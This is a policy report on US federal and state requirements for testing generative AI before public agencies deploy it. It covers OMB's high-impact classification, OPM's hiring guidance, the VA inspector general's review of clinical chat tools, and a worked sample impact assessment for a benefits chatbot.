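# Pre-deployment testing requirements for generative AI used by public agencies in the United States

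## What agencies use generative AI for and what testing it means

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Public agencies in the United States use it, mostly as chatbots and writing assistants, to answer questions from the public, draft documents and support staff who decide cases. Federal memoranda, state orders and laws, and city policies set out what an agency must test, assess and disclose before launching such a system. A system that is almost always right can still give one answer in several thousand that causes someone to lose a benefit. It is much harder to establish whether the required work would catch that answer before launch than to check whether the agency has completed the forms.

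### How a language model writes an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to prompts. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at estimating how likely each possible next fragment of a text is, where a fragment is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, the software computes these probabilities, uses them to draw one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process, hundreds of times for a few paragraphs. Newer models write out intermediate reasoning first, which improves many answers, but they generate that reasoning in the same way. This process can also produce a fluent sentence that gives the wrong deadline.

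The random draw is the main reason the same question can get different answers. Suppose a claimant asks how many days she has to appeal, and at the decisive point the model assigns 95% to "60", which is correct, and 5% to "30". About one claimant in twenty will read the wrong number. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. Halving it squares the odds, from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, so the wrong number appears about once in 360 answers. Fewer claimants are then misinformed, but a tester will probably miss the error. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely fragment. The answer no longer varies, but if "30" is the most likely fragment, every claimant who asks gets the wrong number.

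The probabilities of a model's possible answers also change when a question is asked in Spanish, contains a typing mistake, or follows a long exchange, because each of these changes the prompt. Answers can also change when a vendor replaces its model. Even at a temperature of zero, tiny rounding differences on a busy server can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. One good answer to a test question is therefore only one sample of the answers the system might give. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that with older software, administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, whereas the reasoning behind an AI system's suggestion may be hard to explain or reproduce.

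### Why the product differs from the model

An imagined benefits agency runs a public chatbot, the benefits assistant, which answers one million questions a year. The agency has bought access to a vendor's LLM, but the chatbot on its website has other parts too. With every question, the model receives hidden instructions, written by the agency or its contractor, to keep to the agency's programs, be brief, and send people in distress to a telephone line. A search step finds passages in the agency's manuals and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on current rules instead of its training text. Separate programs called filters block some questions before they reach the model and some answers before they reach the public.

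Each of these parts can correct the model's errors or introduce new ones. If the search step returns last year's manual, the model will repeat last year's income limit. An instruction to be brief may cut off the exception that applies to the person asking. A filter against violent content may block a woman's question about whether she can claim separately after leaving an abusive husband. Tests of the model alone would miss these problems and may find errors that the finished product no longer makes. Tests should therefore cover the assembled product, and a change to any part of it makes earlier results less informative.

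### Who reads the output first

Agencies' uses differ most usefully, for anyone thinking about tests, in who stands between the output and the person it affects.

When a system answers the public directly, no employee checks the answer first. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has disclosed a "VoiceBot" for its call centers among its uses of AI, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A caller who gets a wrong answer often has no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

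The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* lists first drafts, summaries and revisions of documents among the common federal uses of AI. The typical tool is Microsoft Copilot, which works inside Microsoft's office programs. An employee reads the draft, changes it and is responsible for the result, so an error does harm only if that employee misses it. Employees are more likely to miss errors after a long run of good drafts, because they read less carefully.

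Agencies also use generative AI to produce output that informs decisions about people. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, encouraged agencies to use AI in hiring. *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reported that OPM was also exploring new AI tools for its own recruitment systems, USA JOBS and USA Staffing. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM thinks that uses which support the evaluation of applicants probably fall outside the category that calls for closer risk management. The VA has put its summaries of clinical data in that category. In both cases a person makes the decision, but a summary can cause harm by omitting a fact such as an allergy or a qualification. The person deciding would have to go back to the original file to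 notice the omission.

### How much of this there is

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes a yearly inventory of federal agencies' AI uses, excluding those of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries from 41 agencies, 69% more than in 2024 according to Brookings. (Government Executive reported a 105% rise, but it used a 2024 count of 1,757 that was too low.) Some of the growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in what it did (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

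Agencies classed 445 of the entries, or 12%, as high-impact AI. Since April 2025, this federal category has covered AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to services. Nearly half of the 445 are at the VA. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* tallies OMB's file and lists 1,040 uses in full operation, 440 in pilots and 1,479 still in development or purchase, so agencies still have to do pre-launch testing for a large part of the inventory. The tally also includes uses similar to the benefits assistant, with 56 in benefits processing and 150 in service delivery.

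These totals cover all kinds of AI, including image recognition and forecasting. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's auditors at GAO, counted 32 generative AI uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024, while total reported AI uses at those agencies doubled. The closest figures for 2025 count agencies and employees instead of uses. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) found that 86.7% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarize long reports, up from 39.0% in 2024, and that 37 of 45 agencies named Copilot. FedScoop quoted an OMB official as saying that more than three quarters of the large departments and agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

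The jump from 39% to 87% calls for some caution because OMB had changed the reporting form. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency may report everyday uses such as first drafts, summaries and code collectively, unless it has judged a particular use high-impact. A single "yes" can now represent use by thousands of employees. The study seems justified in objecting that the public record contains the least information about the most widespread federal AI, and nothing about the data it handles or who oversees it.

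### What the words mean

Four terms recur in the rules, and officials sometimes treat them as interchangeable. They aren't, because each answers a different question.

Pre-deployment testing means running a system on chosen inputs before it goes into real use, to see how well and how safely it performs. To test the benefits assistant, somebody writes 300 questions and runs them, and a grader, either a person or another program, decides whether each answer is acceptable. The result is the proportion of acceptable answers, say 282 out of 300. How well that figure predicts performance in real use depends on how closely the questions match what claimants will ask and how accurately the grader, who may not know the benefit rules, judges the answers.

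In red-teaming, testers try to make the system produce harmful, false or forbidden outputs. They might pose as a claimant who wants help hiding income, or bury a false premise about eligibility in a long, sympathetic story. This produces a list of failures and ways to cause them, but does not measure how often ordinary claimants will encounter those failures by accident. If testers find no failures, they may only have run out of time or ideas.

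An AI impact assessment is a written record, made before use, of a system's purpose, data, expected benefits, possible harms and safeguards. Officials use it to judge who the system could hurt, how badly, and whether it is still worth using. Its weakness is that an official can write one without running the system. An agency should also use the assessment to decide which wrong answers count as harmful, because testers otherwise have little idea what to look for.

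In a system card, or model card, the developer describes a model or product, its known risks and its test results. The developer of the model inside the benefits assistant has never seen the agency's manuals, instructions or filters. The agency can therefore use the card to learn about a weakness in the model, but not to establish that the assistant is reliable.

The federal inventory records little about such testing. OMB asks about pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment in separate multiple-choice fields, and has no field for the number of test questions or the failure rate. AI Analytics counted 445 high-impact uses. Agencies reported that testing was complete for 45 and in progress for 82, and gave no answer for 318. The blanks make things look worse than they are, since agencies had to answer only for fully deployed uses. But Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed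 uses were missing some required risk information.

### Common errors and rare ones

Failure rate here means the share of answers in real use that are harmful in a defined way. Suppose first that the benefits assistant gives the wrong office hours in 2% of its answers, which comes to 20,000 wrong answers a year, or about 55 a day. A test of 300 representative questions should produce about six wrong answers. Without the test, complaints would probably reach the agency within the week.

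Suppose that in 1 answer in 10,000 the system tells someone there is no need to appeal when the deadline is already running. If each answer goes to a different person, that is about 100 people a year, or two a week, some of whom will lose money they were owed. The same 300 questions would usually miss this error, and a test likely to catch it would need many more. Complaints are not a reliable way to find it either, because people who have been misled about a deadline often don't know it. A rare harmful output is a harmful answer of a defined kind that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower. The difficulty of finding such outputs is the main reason to be wary of a good test score.

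How an agency should test depends on why the bad answers are rare. Every question about appeals may have a small chance of getting a bad answer, in which case only a large number of tests will expose the 100 bad answers. Or they may all come from one unusual situation in which the assistant fails every time, such as when widowed claimants ask about a late spouse's overpayment. A single well-chosen question would expose that fault, while a random sample of thousands might miss it. An agency planning its tests does not know in advance which kind of failure it faces.

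### Who makes the rules, and for whom

Federal rules on agencies' own use of AI come mainly from OMB, which issues them as numbered memoranda to the heads of departments and agencies. In March 2024, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), set minimum practices, which are compulsory steps for managing risk, for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The new memo replaced the two categories with one, high-impact AI, and gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to apply its minimum practices. M-25-22, also issued in April 2025, covers the purchase of AI. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, covers the purchase of LLMs and two principles that President Trump has set for them,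 "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Agencies are still working out how to apply M-26-04, and the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles only in October 2026, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

M-25-21 binds the executive branch, including independent regulatory agencies. It does not bind the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, or the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and it does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system. Vought states that it governs only agencies' own use and creates no rights or obligations for the public, though it affects vendors through their contracts.

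States make their own rules. A governor's executive order binds the agencies under the governor, which in many states excludes the courts, the legislature and separately elected officials such as the attorney general. A statute can also cover local governments or private companies. In cities and counties, the mayor, the council or the technology department sets policy for local departments. That policy may well not cover a school district or transit authority with its own board.

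The requirements for the same chatbot can therefore differ depending on which agency runs it. If the Social Security Administration ran the benefits assistant, OMB's memoranda would apply. A state unemployment office would follow rules set by its governor and legislature. Receiving part of its funding from the federal government would not make it a federal agency under M-25-21, though that funding may come with its own conditions.

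## Deciding whether a federal use must be tested

If a federal agency runs the benefits assistant, M-25-21 applies, but the memo requires testing and an impact assessment before launch only for high-impact AI. For other AI that agencies buy, it only encourages them to track performance. An official therefore has to classify the use first. A wrong classification can do more damage than a poor test, because the agency may then not test the assistant at all.

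### Which AI the memo covers

Vought's memo covers new and existing AI that an agency develops, buys or uses, as well as AI that others run on its behalf, so the assistant is covered even if a contractor operates it. The memo's broad definition of AI includes generative AI, and no system is too simple to count, but software that only follows rules people have written is excluded. A chatbot that offers five buttons and prints a fixed paragraph for each is not covered, but it would be if an LLM wrote the paragraphs.

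Besides national security systems, the memo excludes rulemaking about other people's AI, examining a product because its maker is under investigation, work on general testing standards, and research not meant to produce an application for the agency. The intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact rules, and so are small, short pilots that the Chief AI Officer has certified. Few public chatbots will qualify for any of these exclusions except the one for pilots.

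Microsoft Copilot is probably not exempt as an everyday office product, although the memo's definition of an "AI system" excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. Whether a use is high-impact depends on what the agency does with the output, however ordinary the product. OMB lets agencies report everyday uses collectively, but not high-impact ones.

### The principal basis test

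The memo classes AI as high-impact if an agency's use of it passes two tests. The output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action. That decision or action must also have an effect that is legal, material, binding or simply significant on at least one of the following:

1. the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organization;
2. their access to programs and opportunities such as education, housing, insurance, credit and employment;
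3. their access to critical services or resources that the government provides;
4. people's health and safety;
5. the safety of the public or critical infrastructure;
6. strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive or classified government information.

A benefits agency will seldom have trouble finding a significant effect, because its decisions determine whether people can pay the rent. Nearly all the argument is about "a principal basis", which the memo does not define, though it contains some hints. It uses "a" rather than "the", so one decision can have several principal bases. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But according to a footnote, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact field without counting as high-impact, if its output is not actually a principal basis for what the agency does.

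A later section of the memo defines risk to include risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision. This confuses some readers, but the section doesn't change the definition of high-impact AI. A use can therefore pose a risk under that section without being subject to the memo's required practices.

### The presumed categories and the way out of them

Fifteen categories of use are presumptively high-impact. For generative AI, the most important are patient diagnosis and treatment, federal hiring and personnel decisions, translation that directly informs an agency decision, and benefits. The benefits category covers the ability to apply for critical federal benefits, rulings on applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection, and penalties.

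The presumption is awkwardly drafted because it covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency decision in one of these fields. Read literally, this requires an official to settle the hard question of whether the AI is a principal basis before the presumption applies, and the presumption then adds very little. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), takes a more workable approach. He asks first whether the use belongs to a listed category, and then whether the output is a principal basis. If the use is in a listed category but the official decides that the output is not a principal basis, the official must explain why in writing.

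An "appropriate agency official" sends the Chief AI Officer written documentation that the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer keeps a central record of these determinations, can reverse them at any time and gives the documentation to OMB on request. This conflicts with the table of deadlines at the end of the memo, which has agencies report determinations to OMB annually. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification. OMB's 2025 reporting instructions explain how to publish waivers but not determinations.

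The memo does not specify what the documentation must contain. A sentence stating that a human makes the final decision would arguably satisfy the procedure, but it would not convince anyone who had read the definition. A useful note would describe what the system produces, who reads that output, what else that person reads before acting, and how the agency knows these things.

The 2024 rules were stricter, mostly because the presumption applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings describes the change as a move from that standard to AI that is the principal basis for outcomes, but the 2024 definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI both already contained the words "a principal basis".

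| | 2024 memo (Young) | 2025 memo (Vought) |
|---|---|---|
| Listed purposes | 28, in two lists | 15, in one list |
| When the presumption applies | AI would control or significantly influence the outcome | AI is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Who can rebut it | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the task | An appropriate agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
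| Evidence | A documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context | Written documentation |
| Report to OMB | Within 30 days, with supporting evidence | On request |
| Later checks | Yearly certification | At the Chief AI Officer's discretion |

Under the 2024 memo, a program manager who wanted to keep a chatbot out of the category had to persuade a senior official to sign a risk assessment that OMB would see within a month. Now the manager may be able to write a note and send it to a superior. The list of uses presumed to fall in the category also no longer includes some earlier entries, such as election systems, emotion detection, imitation of a person's voice without consent, student admissions and aid, and child custody. These uses can still meet the definition because the list is not exhaustive, but an official no longer has to rebut a presumption to exclude them.

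### The benefits assistant in three versions

The simplest version of the assistant answers questions about programs, forms and deadlines and has no information about the person asking. Most agencies would probably classify this use as ordinary, because no employee acts on the answers and the agency decides each claim from the claim file.

The argument depends on whose decisions count. The definition refers to "decisions or actions" without specifying whose, whereas the presumed list and the footnote refer to the agency's. If the assistant tells a claimant that she need not appeal, and she lets the deadline pass, the output was a principal basis for her own decision, and very likely the only one. But if only the agency's decisions count, her loss is outside the definition, however many others suffer it. This narrower view fits the text somewhat better, because the footnote paraphrases the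 definition in terms of agency decisions, though one could argue that answering her was itself an agency action. The 100 or so people a year whom the assistant misleads about appeals, in the earlier example, are all users of this plain version, so under the narrower view the agency might have no duty under M-25-21 to look for the error before launch.

If the assistant asks about age, income and household and then says whether the person seems eligible, it still makes no formal decision, and someone told "no" can still apply. But many people will not fill in a long form after the agency's website has told them they seem ineligible, and the category of uses presumed to be high-impact covers the ability to apply as well as the decision on an application. To rebut the presumption, an official would need evidence that a negative reply does not in practice stop people from applying. For example,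 the agency might follow up a sample of people who received one and find that most applied anyway. Without such evidence, high-impact is the safer classification and probably the correct one.

In the last version, the assistant reads incoming applications and marks each one as likely eligible, likely ineligible or incomplete before a caseworker opens it. This use falls within the benefits category, and the dispute is about how the caseworker uses the mark. The mark may have little effect if she reads the whole file and reasons from it. But if a full reading takes 25 minutes and she must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day, she has only eight minutes for each and must be relying partly on the mark. The mark can also do harm without any visible decision, as when an application wrongly marked incomplete waits for weeks in a queue that nobody reviews. If the assistant also translates applications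 from Spanish for the caseworker, the translation category applies too.

### The case for a narrow reading and for a broad one

Defenders of a narrow reading can point out that "principal" must exclude some outputs. If every output that informs a decision counted, the category would include most modern office software, and the few people who know how to test AI would spend their time on harmless uses. Vought also wants risk management to be proportionate to the expected risk. Delay also harms people. In OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, the agency's chief information officer, Adam Starr, put the average time to fill a federal job at 87 days and complained that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard.

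Critics think the test exempts too many uses. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, called it "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the same reporter that it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She argued that risky systems usually supply information to a person, and that it is hard to tell when that information has become a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover a program that corrects the grammar of a denial letter.

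The better argument for reading the definition broadly is that wrongly classing a use as ordinary can do more harm than wrongly classing it as high-impact. An agency that wrongly classes a use as high-impact spends money on an unnecessary test and assessment and perhaps loses a few months, but one that makes the opposite mistake may never look for errors that the people affected cannot recognize. This argument is strongest where errors are rare and hard to notice, and weakest where an employee sees every output and can easily check it.

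### OPM's reading for federal hiring

Kupor's memo of August 27, 2026 is the most detailed attempt so far to apply the test to one field. In OPM's view, an output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's own review supplies the justification. Kupor adds that human oversight does not by itself exempt a use. The official has to ask what actually justified the decision in the documented workflow.

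On this basis, OPM considers four groups of uses generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and related material, helping evaluate applicants, checking files before a job offer, and analyzing completed hiring in the aggregate. Helping evaluate applicants includes screening résumés and summarizing candidates. Even scoring and ranking can be considered not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers.

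Each exemption has conditions, and a use that doesn't meet them becomes high-impact. This happens if an official adopts an AI-drafted job description without substantive, documented review, or if nobody validates AI-written interview questions against the job's actual duties. It also happens if officials approve eligibility findings without looking at the underlying record, or if the recorded reason for rejecting someone only restates the AI's reason. A score that nobody can trace also counts as a principal basis for the decision, no matter who signs the decision.

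The memo includes sample wording for the note to the Chief AI Officer, with a commitment to reconsider if an audit shows that the review is not working as described. Even when a use is exempt, agencies must verify before deployment and periodically afterwards that, among other things, AI-assisted ranking applies veterans' preference correctly. The memo gives OPM's opinion, formed in consultation with OMB. Agencies remain responsible for their own determinations, and M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with the memo. A benefits agency could use the same reasoning for its pre-screening tool, but it could not cite the memo as authority.

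Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the guidance was generally a positive step. He was most troubled by its treatment of applicant evaluation, where a summary or recommendation can heavily influence who gets the job even when none of the minimum practices apply.

Kupor's test is better than asking whether a human signs off, but it is hard to satisfy honestly. One condition is that the official would reach the same result from the source documents, which an agency can know only by comparing decisions. It would need to have a second official decide, say, 50 applications without the AI's summary, then count the disagreements. This comparison is itself a fairly good test, so an agency can support its claim to be exempt from testing only by doing some testing. Kupor comes close to conceding this when he asks for sampling and quality assurance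 "sufficient to support the official's reliance", though he doesn't specify the sample size.

### The VA's chat tools

A department can also avoid the question of whether a tool must be tested by classifying it without examining how staff use it. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on June 11 by the VA's independent watchdog, its Office of Inspector General, found that the VA had done this. Inspectors worked from October 14, 2025 to February 5, 2026, with a break of about three weeks during the government shutdown, and sent the VA a preliminary warning about patient safety on January 15. They interviewed leaders in the department's technology office and in the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the VA's hospitals, and read policies, internal messages and minutes. They did not test the tools' accuracy.

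The review covered two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which the VA lets staff use with patient information. The VA could not measure how much staff used them for clinical work. The inspectors found partial evidence in an application where employees shared prompts. Of 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries. The VA's AI offices offered tips on writing prompts but did not check the prompts or their outputs.

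The VA had not classified either tool as high-impact, so none of the minimum practices applied. But it had classified Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note, as high-impact and had applied the practices to it, including pre-deployment testing. Most of the shared clinical prompts were for much the same task. A doctor could therefore get a draft note from Ambient AI Scribe, which the VA had tested for that purpose, or by pasting a transcript into one of the other two tools, which it had not tested for that purpose.

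VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed each user's responsibility. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text, including entries for a patient's record. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors agreed that this was consistent with M-25-21's instruction to remove bureaucratic obstacles, but they thought it neglected the memo's requirement for safeguards proportionate to risk.

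To show what might go wrong, the inspectors cited a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical notes. The model fabricated content in 1.5% of sentences, and 44% of the fabrications were major, meaning they might have affected diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. It also left out 3.5% of clinically relevant sentences, and 17% of these omissions were major. That is about one major fabrication in 150 sentences and one major omission in 170. The study tested a different system from the VA's, but these rates are well above the threshold for a rare harmful output, and a modest test would find errors that frequent.

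The VA could not tell from its own records whether such errors had reached patients. The inspectors searched its patient safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. This is weak evidence of safety because the system had no category for AI, and staff had no way to identify notes that a chat tool had drafted.

VA OIG recommended that the Under Secretary for Health define which clinical uses of the chat tools are permitted and who oversees them, evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should also cover the chat tools, and build AI risks into existing patient safety programs. The Under Secretary agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two. A working group is to write guidance on performance assessments before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse.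 The target date for all three recommendations is April 2027, a year after OMB's deadline for high-impact uses. Neither the recommendations nor the VA's response includes reclassifying the tools.

They had also used Copilot Chat to review transcripts and documents for this report. They classed that use as not high-impact because the AI was not the principal basis for any decision, and said they had confirmed its output against the source material. This is a fair example of how to apply the narrow reading properly. It also shows the kind of checking that the VA could not show its clinicians were doing.

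### Waivers

A determination removes a use from the high-impact category, whereas a waiver keeps it there but excuses it from one or more minimum practices, which can include testing. Only the Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver, after a written risk assessment of the particular system in its context. The officer must find either that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or that it would be an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. A shortage of testers would not clearly meet either condition, though an agency under pressure might argue that it meets the second.

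The Chief AI Officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, reconsider it if conditions change, and certify each year that it remains valid. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to publish a summary and justification of each waiver. If an agency withholds a use from the public inventory, it must still publish the number of practices waived for that use. Some agencies have stricter rules. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

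For an official who wants to avoid testing, a determination is much easier than a waiver. It needs a less senior signature and no formal risk assessment, and it removes every minimum practice at once. A reviewer who finds no waivers at an agency should therefore read its determinations before concluding that it has done all the testing it should. Kupor tells agencies to keep determinations and waivers separate, which at least makes this check possible.

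### What the inventories show

The 2025 inventory listed 445 high-impact uses, 12.3% of all entries. For 2024, Brookings counted 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, or 16.5%. (MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* (2024) gave 227, from an earlier and smaller version of the list.) The share fell partly because NASA reported its uses more fully. Most of them are research, and NASA classes only one as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so most of the decline has other causes.

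Looser classification is one of them, though perhaps not the largest. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept the equivalent status and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the status. This comparison cannot show how agencies would have classified their many new uses under the old rules.

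FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, about one for every four that they did class as high-impact. The count excludes any use that officials never recognized as belonging to a presumed high-impact category. No comparable figure exists for waivers because OMB's inventory form has no field for them, so anyone who wants a total has to collect the waiver summaries from each agency's website.

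Agencies also change their classifications. Several revised their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from uses that would otherwise have had to comply or stop. FedScoop (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security did not post its revised inventory until July and that some of the changes puzzled outside experts. When FedScoop asked 28 agencies how they had met the deadline, the VA was among those that had fulfilled the requirements. VA GPT and Copilot Chat did not affect its compliance because the VA had never classified them as high-impact.

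## What federal rules require of tests and impact assessments

If the benefits agency plans to launch the version of the assistant that tells people whether they seem eligible, and accepts that this use is high-impact AI, it must test the assistant and assess its impact before launch. Vought sets out the testing duty in two sentences but doesn't specify what result the test must produce, so an agency can comply and still know little about how often its chatbot is wrong.

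### The testing clause

Under the heading "Conduct Pre-Deployment Testing", Vought tells agencies to develop testing and prepare risk mitigation plans that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and identify the expected benefits. A risk mitigation plan sets out what could go wrong and what the agency will do about it. Tests of the assistant should therefore use the kinds of questions claimants ask, including their spelling mistakes and half-remembered program names, and the grader should consider what would happen to a person who acted on the answer. A vendor's score on a general knowledge exam would not be enough, because claimants' benefits do not depend on the exam answers.

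The other sentence covers cases where an agency cannot inspect the vendor's model or its training data, as is usually true when it buys a chatbot. Vought still requires the agency to test the system by another method, such as putting questions to the service and observing the answers, or giving test data to the vendor and obtaining the results.

It is much better for the agency to ask the questions itself. Staff who run 300 questions see every answer and can repeat the ones that look odd. If the vendor runs them, the agency has to trust it to report every answer and to use the same settings the public will get. The vendor also keeps the questions and could train its system on them. Vought's memo encourages agencies to check that vendors do not train on test data, because doing so can raise a score without improving the product. An agency that has to go through its vendor can protect itself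 with little extra work by holding back 100 of the questions and running them on the finished chatbot.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

Young had asked for more in the 2024 memo. The disparity requirement in the table below applied only to rights-impacting AI, while the other requirements also applied to safety-impacting AI.

| | 2024 memo (Young) | 2025 memo (Vought) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
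| Realism of test conditions | Conditions should mirror real use as closely as possible, and tests must cover components that rely on the AI | Testing should reflect expected real-world outcomes | Weakened |
| What results must show | The AI will achieve its benefits and the agency has sufficiently reduced the risks; otherwise the agency should not use it | Nothing specific; the agency identifies benefits and plans how to reduce risks | Dropped |
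| Testing without access to the model | Query the service, or have the vendor run the agency's test data | The same, almost word for word | Kept |
| Disparity testing | Compare performance across demographic groups, reduce harmful disparities, and stop using the AI for decisions if that fails | Describe what the data contains about protected groups, and any plans to reduce expected discrimination | Test dropped, description kept |
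| Independent review | A body outside the development team checks the assessment and test results, and whether benefits outweigh risks | A colleague outside the development team comments on the assessment | Weakened |
| Public notice | A plain-language inventory entry, and timely notice to people who use the service and are likely to feel its effects | A public inventory, but no notice to users | Mostly dropped |

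The most important change is in what test results must show. Young told agencies to demonstrate through their test results that the system would deliver its benefits at an acceptable risk, "or else the agency should not use the AI". This made good results a condition of launch, though not a strict one, because Young wrote "should" rather than "must" and each agency judged for itself what was sufficient. Still, a manager with bad results had to explain why the launch was going ahead.

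Vought kept part of this idea in the overview of M-25-21, where he writes that agencies "must" stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. But he does not tie this order to a test, so an agency that has not looked for a problem has no reason to stop. Suppose that in 4 of 300 test answers the assistant wrongly tells an eligible person that she seems ineligible. Under the 2024 text, the agency was supposed to fix this or show that the risk was acceptable. Under the 2025 text, it needs a mitigation plan, and adding a link to the application form below each answer might count as one.

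To test for disparities, the agency would have asked the assistant the same questions as different groups of claimants would phrase them, for example in English and in Spanish, and compared the failure rates. Vought asks only for plans to deal with negative impacts that the agency anticipates, but comparing failure rates can reveal a disparity that nobody suspected.

Young encouraged agencies to end testing with closely monitored pilots and limited releases. Vought instead exempts certified pilots from the minimum practices, although agencies must still apply those practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. An agency may therefore let a small group of real claimants use a chatbot before anyone has tested it properly.

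### The impact assessment, item by item

Young's impact assessment had three parts, covering purpose, risks and data. Vought's has seven, and some of the additions improve the record, especially the signature of the person who accepts the risk. But he left out several of Young's more searching instructions. She told agencies to assess "failure modes", the ways the AI and the wider system could fail, either on their own or when people used them. She also asked whether the data covered the range of real inputs, and told agencies not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

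Each item of the 2025 assessment below has a sample entry in italics for the eligibility version of the assistant. All figures are invented.

1. The purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis and compared with the agency's existing process. *The assistant tells people whether they seem eligible before they apply. The agency expects it to answer 250,000 questions a year that now go to the call center, where the average wait is 22 minutes. In a sample of 400 recorded calls, staff gave a wrong answer about eligibility in 12.*

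2. The quality of the data and the capability of the model, including how the agency collected and prepared the data, what it contains about legally protected groups, and whether the agency will publish it. *The assistant answers from the current program manual, which the eligibility office checked in May. The vendor has described its training data only in general terms. Staff wrote 300 test questions from last year's call records, removed all names, and translated 60 questions into Spanish. Some questions mention age or disability. The records tell us nothing about people who never call. The agency will not publish the questions, because vendors could train on them.*

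3. The potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with any planned mitigation. *An eligible person may read that she seems ineligible and never apply. This happened in 4 of 300 test answers, which would mean about 3,300 people a year. The team corrected the search step, and the error did not recur in 300 new questions. Every negative answer will carry a link to the application form. The privacy impact assessment covers medical details that claimants may type in. Without the assistant, some callers will continue to hang up before anyone answers.*

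4. The schedule for reassessment, and the procedure after a significant modification. *Every six months, and before any change to the model, instructions, manual or filters goes live, staff will rerun all 600 questions and add 100 new ones.*

5. The direct costs and any expected savings. *License and hosting: $400,000 a year. Testing before launch: $90,000. Expected saving in call center time: $600,000 a year.*

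6. The results of independent review. *A policy analyst in the appeals office, who had no part in building the assistant, read this assessment. She noted that no question concerned a late spouse's overpayment, and that staff had run each question only once.*

7. The signature of the person accepting the risk. *I have read this assessment and the reviewer's comments, and I accept the remaining risk. Director of Benefits Operations.*

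This assessment is more candid than the memo requires. Vought asks for evidence of the expected benefit but not for a figure on harm, so the third entry could say only that some answers may be inaccurate and that a disclaimer will advise people to check them. An outsider who obtains an assessment should look for the number of harmful answers and the number of questions tested. The error rate of existing staff also matters, because an assistant that gets eligibility wrong in 1% of its answers may be an improvement on a call center that gets it wrong in 3%.

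Even the retest in the specimen could easily miss a rare mistake. If the corrected assistant still made the same mistake once in 1,000 answers, a test of 300 new questions would miss it about three times in four.

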